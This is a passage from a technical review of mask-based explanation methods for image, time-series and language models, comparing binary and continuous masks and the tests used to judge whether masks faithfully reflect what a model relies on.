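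One circuit of fewer than 20 features recovered 95 per cent of the full model's margin between the right and wrong answers. On a task of predicting what Python prints when a program looks up a name in a dictionary, the learned masks clearly outperformed a ranking by integrated gradients, which recovered less than half of the margin. Ten masks trained with different size penalties were almost perfectly nested, although the method did not require this.

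The most convincing evidence comes from a prediction about new prompts. The dictionary circuit relied on features that respond to any repeated word, which suggested that the model would fail if the requested name appeared in the dictionary as a value but not as a key. It did fail, assigning a probability of only 8 per cent to the correct error message and 66 per cent to a wrong digit. But the circuit shows only which information the model needs at each of the four depths, not where the model computes it.

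A circuit's size also depends on how the model was trained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares ordinary language models with models whose training forces most weights to be zero. At a similar loss on general text, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task, so these circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A large circuit in an ordinary model may reflect a tangled network, so a better search might not shrink it much.

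### Partial values as a stricter test

Recent work on splitting a network's weights into simple components uses partial values on purpose. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces a method that learns an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each input, then draws the mask value at random between $g$ and 1:

$$m = g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad r \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

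A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any mask value from 0 to 1, and the output should hardly change whichever value is drawn. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same rule to language models and stresses that the importance is not itself the mask.

This is a stricter requirement than passing one binary test. Suppose one component adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5. A binary mask that removes both leaves the result unchanged, so both look unimportant. With random mask values of 0.7 and 0.2, the result shifts by 2.5, and the search has to raise their importance. A component with a dip like the breast pixel's would also count as important, even if removing it fully made no difference. The stricter requirement is useful for finding weights the model can do without at any strength, but it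 can overstate importance if half-strength components never occur in normal use.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that masks with values from 0 to 1 on individual weights or neurons are biased towards components that line up with single weights or neurons. A mechanism spread across many weights may have no clean description as a list of weights to keep, whether the mask is binary or continuous.

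## Whether masks reflect the model: tests and results

The best mask for a search's objective can still misrepresent what the model used. Nobody knows which pixels a classifier depended on in an ordinary photograph, so researchers test masks indirectly. Each test favors masks with a particular property, and scores on several of the tests barely depend on whether the mask is binary.

### What the measures reward

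Crabbé and van der Schaar measure sharpness with mask entropy:

$$S(m) = -\sum_i \big[m_i\ln m_i + (1-m_i)\ln(1-m_i)\big].$$

A value of 0 or 1 adds nothing to a mask's entropy, and a value of 0.5 adds the most, 0.69. The robin mask with eight pixels at 0.5 therefore has an entropy of 5.5. The mask that keeps the four bird pixels in full has an entropy of 0, but so does a mask that keeps four lawn pixels in full. Swapping the kept and removed parts doesn't change the entropy, so entropy can't show whether a mask keeps the right parts.

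Crabbé and van der Schaar interpret a mask value as the probability that a part of the input matters, so 0.5 means it is uncertain whether the part matters. If 0.5 instead means that the part is kept at half strength, it can be a definite result, and low entropy only makes the mask easier to read.

Insertion and deletion curves test a map's ranking of the parts. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from a fully replaced picture, restores the parts from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and records the score after each step. A large area under this curve is good. For the deletion curve, the tester starts from the whole picture and removes the highest-ranked parts first, so a small area is good. If a map ranks the robin's head first, then the breast and then the lawn, the area under the insertion curve is about 0.78. If the lawn comes first and does not raise the score on its own, the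 area is below 0.2.

These curves depend only on how the mask ranks the parts. Map values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for the head, breast and lawn give the same curves as values of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The tester fully restores or fully removes each part, so the model never receives a part at the strength given by a continuous mask. A binary mask doesn't fully rank the parts, because all the parts it keeps tie for first place. It fixes only one point on each curve, where the area restored or removed equals the mask's area, and the rest depends on how the software breaks ties. A good insertion score is therefore evidence for a ranking, but it doesn't show whether the mask was sharp.

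The pointing game uses even less of the map, only its highest point. It counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the named class, and reports the share of hits. This measures agreement with human labels rather than faithfulness to the classifier. In the "chocolate sauce" photograph, the classifier depended on the spoon, but a map with its highest point there would count as a miss if the label covered only the sauce.

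Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, borrow two terms from logic. A method is complete if it can find a convincing mask for every label to which the network gives a high probability. (For Shapley values, completeness instead means that they add up to a score difference.) A method is sound if it can't find convincing masks for labels to which the network gives a low probability. Suppose the classifier gives the robin photograph a probability of 0.90 for "robin" and 0.02 for "goldfinch". Completeness requires the method to find a mask that keeps "robin" high, for example at 0.85. If the method can also find a mask that raises "goldfinch" to 0.80, it isn't sound. It can produce support for a label that the network rejected, so its mask for "robin" is weaker evidence too.

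The usual tests, which keep the highest-ranked pixels and check the score, measure only completeness. Soundness is a reason to restrict the search even when the restriction lowers the score. Gupta and colleagues' experiments suggest that soundness helps justify two common precautions, using a total-variation penalty and enlarging a coarse mask. A user can check soundness on a single picture by running the search for a few wrong labels at the same mask area.

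### Masks that change the score for the wrong reason

Adversarial masks are the clearest failure. Fong and Vedaldi show one for a photograph of a cup. They searched for a mask that lowered the scores of the five most likely classes, using constant, noise and blur fills together. The resulting mask left the cup in place but added structured swirls along its rim, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the picture correctly. For a photograph of a maypole, they used only a constant fill, and the mask left the pole in place but added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky.

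The cup search used penalties ten times weaker than usual, which may explain the swirls. But the maypole search used the same size and smoothness weights as Fong and Vedaldi's standard runs, so those two penalties were not enough to prevent an adversarial mask with a constant fill. Both masks were continuous, but a binary mask can also form a pattern by replacing some pixels and keeping others.

The outline of a binary mask can itself affect the classifier's score. If a mask removes the robin exactly and fills the gap with flat grey, the picture still contains a grey silhouette of a bird. The classifier may respond to that silhouette, so the score falls less than it should and the robin seems less important than it is. In the preservation game, a bird-shaped piece of lawn could raise the "robin" score although it shows no part of the bird. A researcher can check for this by applying the same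 outline to a photograph without a bird. If the score rises there too, the shape is responsible for part of the effect. Blur and soft edges weaken the silhouette but can leave its rough shape visible.

Learned masks can also encode the prediction. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train one network to select parts of the input and a second to predict the label from those parts. When the two are trained together, the selector can learn to encode the label in which parts it keeps. Suppose it always keeps the top-left pixel for a cat and the top-right pixel for a dog. The predictor can then give the right answer from the pixel's position, even if both pixels show only background. The mask is small, binary and perfectly predictive, but it doesn't show which features distinguish cats from dogs. A continuous mask could use the same code,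 or encode the label in its value at a single pixel.

Jethani and colleagues detect such codes with a separate predictor trained to work from any subset of the input. This predictor hasn't learned the code, so it can succeed only if the kept pixels contain real evidence. A fixed classifier offers similar protection because it can't adapt to the masks. Phang and colleagues tried both a fixed classifier and one they kept training on masked pictures. They stopped the mask generator's objective from changing the classifier directly, but note that the retrained classifier could still learn to classify from the evidence a mask had removed.

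Even with a fixed classifier, a mask may preserve the output while the network reaches it through a different computation. For the whole photograph, the "robin" score might depend on detectors for the red breast and the beak. When only the head remains, a detector for round shapes on a blurred background might make up for the lost part of the score. The mask would then pass a sufficiency test but misrepresent the original computation. Comparing internal activations can reveal the change, and two of the newer methods do this during the search. Suhail and colleagues (2025) match activations inside the network, and Karimzadeh and colleagues match the final internal representation. But two pictures can have similar activations at one layer after different computations in earlier layers, so matching only the final representation gives weaker evidence than matching activations throughout the network.

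Smoothing, the usual protection against unnatural patterns, also limits how fine a mask's detail can be. In the released software for extremal perturbations, the smoothing kernel stays at full strength for 10.5 pixels around a point. Such a mask can't keep a thin wire and remove the sky on either side of it, even if the classifier depended only on the wire. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, which introduces ShearletX, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2023) argue that smooth masks can't separate fine patterns that matter to the classifier from nearby ones that don't.

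ShearletX masks the coefficients of a shearlet transform instead of the pixels. The transform describes a picture as a sum of small elements with different positions, sizes and directions. Keeping a few of them can preserve an edge or a texture without the whole region around it. ShearletX has no smoothness penalty and relies on sparsity to prevent artefacts, which Kolek and colleagues define as edges that appear in the explanation but not in the original picture. The result can show finer detail than a pixel mask, but it isn't a region a user could cut out of the photograph. A smooth binary mask is therefore still better for locating the evidence, while ShearletX is better for identifying which edge or texture the classifier used there.

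### Checking masks against the model

Changing the picture can test whether a mask reflects the model. On a photograph of a truck, Fong and Vedaldi's mask covered the upper half of the vehicle, while another method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box chosen from the mask strongly lowered the "truck" score, whereas blurring the bumper raised it from 0.717 to 0.850. For this picture, the mask was the better guide to what supported the model's label.

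They extended the idea to many pictures by drawing the tightest box around the highlighted part of each map, blurring everything inside, and looking for the smallest box that lowered the score by a given percentage. Their masks gave the smallest boxes on average for falls of 80, 90, 95 and 99 per cent. Turning every map into a rectangle makes the comparison fairer to methods with diffuse maps, but the test still favours the masks because they were found by searching for small areas whose blurring lowers the score, which is also what the test measures.

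Another experiment used pictures in which the cause of the classifier's error was known. Fong and Vedaldi added faint adversarial noise that changed the predicted label, then computed a deletion mask for the wrong label. A small classifier trained on 4,000 masks could distinguish these masks from those for clean pictures with 93.6 per cent accuracy. Applying the masks to 5,000 adversarial pictures restored the original label as the top prediction in 40.6 per cent of cases.

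This suggests that the masks respond to what misled the network, but blur alone may explain much of the recovery, because blurring any large region removes fine patterns such as adversarial noise. A control with randomly placed masks of the same area would show how much the location contributed.

A more basic test checks whether the mask depends on the trained network at all. Fong and colleagues replaced the weights of VGG-16, an image classifier, with random values, starting at the last layer and working back to the first. Their masks changed markedly, unlike the maps of some gradient methods. Phang and colleagues' masks passed the same test. The test can detect a map that only traces edges in the picture, but passing it doesn't show that a mask is faithful. An adversarial mask would probably pass too, since it exploits the details of particular weights.

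Phang and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell steeply as they removed more pixels, so the masks had covered information useful for recognising the classes. But the masks explain a different classifier, and the new ones can learn to predict the class from the shape of the holes. If every picture of a robin has a robin-shaped hole, the label is still easy to predict, and a mask with an accurate outline would score too low.

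### Scores in the pointing game

Fong and colleagues ran the pointing game on 4,952 pictures from VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, whose pictures contain more and smaller objects. They compared extremal perturbations with RISE and with Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their gradients to make a coarse continuous map. The table gives the percentage of hits for VGG-16 and for ResNet-50, a deeper classifier.

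| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations did slightly better than RISE in all four settings but beat Grad-CAM in only one. Always pointing at the centre scores 69.6 per cent on VOC, so the COCO scores separate the methods better.

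The table compares pointing-game results for three continuous maps, one of them built from nearly binary masks, so it can't show whether binary masks are more faithful. Fong and colleagues made that map by adding up masks of four different areas and blurring the sum to obtain a single highest point. They also used smaller areas for COCO, based on the size of its objects and not on the classifier.

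Fong and Vedaldi's continuous masks of 2017 had scored much lower, at 37.5 per cent on about 20,000 COCO pictures, compared with 41.1 for Grad-CAM and 44.5 for occlusion with a simple patch. Most of the 14-point rise to 51.5 per cent may be due to the change of set-up rather than the change from continuous to binary masks. The earlier test used GoogLeNet and a different selection of pictures, and Grad-CAM rose by 13 points between the same two tests even though its maps were continuous both times. The mask methods also differed in their objective, which was deletion in 2017 and preservation in 2019.

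Fong and Vedaldi hadn't expected a good score, because the deletion game searches for the smallest part that matters or for a spurious cue, and neither has to lie on the labelled object. They also found that their masks failed on very small objects, which they attributed to the size and smoothness penalties.

The rule for converting a continuous map into a region can also change which method scores better. In a second test, Fong and Vedaldi drew boxes around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often the box was wrong. When they set a threshold on the map's values, their masks had an error of 44.0 per cent and excitation backpropagation, a method that traces the score back through the network, had 46.1. When they used the same maps but set a threshold on the share of the map's total that the region contains, the errors were 43.1 and 38.7. A binary mask has the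 advantage of avoiding this choice, although the researcher has already made a similar one by fixing the area.

Phang and colleagues' results show most clearly that locating an object isn't the same as explaining a classifier. Their mask generator had a localisation error of 33.2 per cent when they trained it against a changing pool of classifiers, and 36.1 per cent when they trained it against a single fixed one. But they warn that masks from the pool-trained generator may not adequately explain any particular classifier, because those masks are meant to show everything that some classifier might use.

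Simple baselines did surprisingly well in the same experiments. A box around the whole picture had an error of only 50.9 per cent. Another measure, from Dabkowski and Gal, crops the picture to a box around the mask, enlarges the crop and combines the classifier's probability with a penalty on the box's size. A fixed box covering the central half of every picture scored better on this measure than any of the continuous masks from Phang and colleagues. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a mask can do well on such tests without revealing much about the model.

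### Does making a mask sharper help?

Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their continuous masks still work after conversion to binary ones. They blurred each mask further, applied thresholds from 0 to 0.95, and used the resulting binary masks to edit 5,000 ImageNet pictures with constant, noise and blur fills. The score fell quickly with all three fills as the threshold rose, even though the search had used only blur. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to cover the part the original mask identified.

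This is good evidence against one kind of adversarial mask. A pattern that depended on exact partial values or on one particular fill would probably have stopped working. The steady fall in the score is less informative, because a higher threshold removes more of the picture, which usually lowers the score. The experiment included no continuous mask of equal size for comparison, and no binary mask of equal size in another place. It shows that these masks still work after conversion to binary, but not that the binary version is more faithful.

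Another of their experiments used the masks' continuous values. They had noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet, so they averaged the mask values around labelled eyes and feet in 3,558 pictures of 76 kinds of animal. Lower values mean stronger removal, and eyes ranked as more important than feet for every kind. The average value at the feet was 3.82 times that at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison. Binary masks could answer the same question by counting how often each part is removed. Neither method shows whether the part ranked as more important also has the larger effect on the score. Testing that would require blurring the eyes and feet separately.

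Phang and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. In two pairs of experiments, they varied the mask type but used the same generative model within each pair to fill in the removed regions. Pixel average precision measures how well the mask values separate the object's pixels from the background across all thresholds.

| Classifier | Mask | Localisation error (%) | Pixel average precision (%) | Average mask value (%) |
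|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Continuous | 39.4 | 52.6 | 42.4 |
| Fixed | Binary | 42.9 | 41.0 | 56.3 |
| Retrained | Continuous | 33.6 | 56.9 | 46.7 |
| Retrained | Binary | 38.1 | 49.2 | 39.0 |

The binary masks did worse in both pairs. Part of the gap in average precision comes from the measure itself, because a continuous mask can be right at some thresholds and wrong at others, while a binary mask divides the pixels in only one way. Localisation error is fairer because it first converts every mask to a binary one, using the mask's average value as the threshold. The binary masks were still about 4 points worse on this measure.

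Mask size is a confounder. Binary masks were larger than continuous ones with the fixed classifier and smaller with the retrained one. Since they did worse both times, size alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the gap could be larger or smaller if the masks were the same size. Optimisation is another possible cause. Binary sampling gives noisier or biased gradients, so the generator may have learned less well. In that case the results would be evidence of a problem with this way of training binary masks rather than with binary masks in general. All the measures in the table use human labels, so none tests faithfulness directly.

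### Entropy in time-series experiments

Time series allow a better test of faithfulness, because researchers can write a model whose relevant inputs they know. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments, the model used only a few of 50 features. Dynamask's nearly binary masks had an entropy of 0.7 over the relevant entries, compared with 11 to 12.6 for four other methods. In a second experiment, the model used only a few of the time steps, and the entropy was 7.1 for Dynamask and 48 to 55 for the other methods.

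Dynamask also seemed to find far more of the relevant entries. Its average recall, the share of relevant entries above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.58 in the first experiment, while the other methods had 0.14 to 0.16. But all of them had an average precision of 0.99 or 1.00, so nearly every entry they marked was relevant. The other methods seem to have ranked the right entries highest but given many of them low values, which reduces average recall. Most of Dynamask's advantage in this experiment may therefore come from its sharper masks and not from identifying the relevant entries better.

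A third experiment gives stronger support, because Dynamask's masks were more accurate as well as sharper. Crabbé and van der Schaar generated series in which exactly one of three features determined the label at each time step, and trained a recurrent network on them. Dynamask's precision, averaged over thresholds, was 0.88, while the other methods' was between 0.42 and 0.63. Integrated gradients had a higher recall, 0.78 against Dynamask's 0.70, but scored 87 per cent of the entries above 0.5. Dynamask scored 32 per cent above 0.5, close to the true third. However, the true answer comes from how the data were generated, and the trained network may have relied on something else.

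Hospital records have no known correct explanation to check a mask against. Sun and colleagues compared methods that explain a network's predictions of death in intensive care. ES-Mask had a mask entropy of 0.00, Dynamask 0.77, and the other four methods between 26 and 192. ES-Mask allows only zeros and ones, so its entropy is always 0, whichever inputs it selects. A single entry at 0.5 contributes 0.69, so Dynamask's total of 0.77 means its masks were already almost completely binary, and the difference between the two methods has no practical importance.

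ES-Mask also changed the prediction more than Dynamask did, with a cross-entropy of 0.088 compared with 0.072. Both masks were sharp, so sharpness can't explain the difference. As in the comparison with CGS-Mask, the test favours the method that searches for the largest change in the prediction.

### Outlines compared with smooth masks

Karimzadeh and colleagues compared their optimised outlines with Fong and colleagues' smooth masks on 100 pictures each from ImageNet and COCO. They used ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. Relevance mass is the share of the map's total value that falls on the labelled object.

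| Pictures and model | Smooth masks | Outlines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.806 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet, DINO | 0.758 | 0.814 |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 0.514 | 0.602 |
| COCO, DINO | 0.538 | 0.652 |

The outlines did better in three of the four settings, but with only 100 pictures the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in all four.

For a binary mask, two further measures, complexity and sparseness, measure only its area, though they appear to describe how readable a map is. Complexity is the entropy of the map after its values are rescaled to add up to 1, so a binary mask that keeps $k$ pixels has a complexity of $\ln k$. Sparseness is the Gini index, which for a binary mask is 1 minus the area. Complexity differs from mask entropy, which is 0 for any binary mask.

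By this estimate, the outlines' sparseness of 0.843 on COCO with ResNet-50 corresponds to an area of about 16 per cent of the image, and the smooth masks' 0.910 to about 9 per cent. The comparison therefore didn't hold size constant. A larger region is usually harder to fit inside an object, so the outlines' higher relevance mass on COCO is somewhat more impressive than it first appears. But their rounded shape suits many objects, which may explain the higher relevance mass without any difference in faithfulness.

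The faithfulness test, which checks whether removing highly rated regions lowers the prediction, gave results too uncertain to favour either method. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, smooth masks scored 0.091 and outlines 0.050, with widely overlapping intervals. For DINO, the article's main results give outlines 0.045 and smooth masks −0.052, but the appendix reverses the order, with −0.033 for outlines and 0.010 for smooth masks. Both intervals in the appendix include 0. The claim that outlines keep a positive faithfulness score where most other methods fail therefore has little support.

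The experiment with several areas is more convincing because it uses random circles to control for location, which the 5,000-picture test did not. Karimzadeh and colleagues fixed the outline's area at values from 10 to 70 per cent and compared how well the optimised outlines and the random circles preserved the network's internal representation. Preservation improved with area, as expected. The experiment still doesn't show whether a continuous mask with the same total would have done better.

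To test consistency, Karimzadeh and colleagues started the search from nine positions in the same picture. Every run ended on the same object, with small differences in the boundary. They describe the outlines as more consistent between runs than dense masks, which have a separate value for each pixel or grid point, but this test didn't include any dense masks. Agreement between runs also doesn't imply faithfulness, because a search that strongly favors round, compact regions would produce similar outlines even if the classifier depended on thin or scattered evidence.

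None of these experiments isolates the effect of making the mask binary. The outlines and smooth masks differ in shape, size, objective and type of blur, and both are nearly binary. A cleaner test would run two searches on the same classifier with the same fill, smoothing and starting mask. One would use the sorting loss for $k$ pixels, and the other would limit the mask's L1 norm to $k$. The test would then score both masks unchanged, and score the continuous one again after setting its $k$ largest values to 1 and the rest to 0. If the continuous mask did better only before this conversion, its advantage would depend on partly kept pixels. If it still did better afterwards, the relaxed search would have found a better set of pixels.
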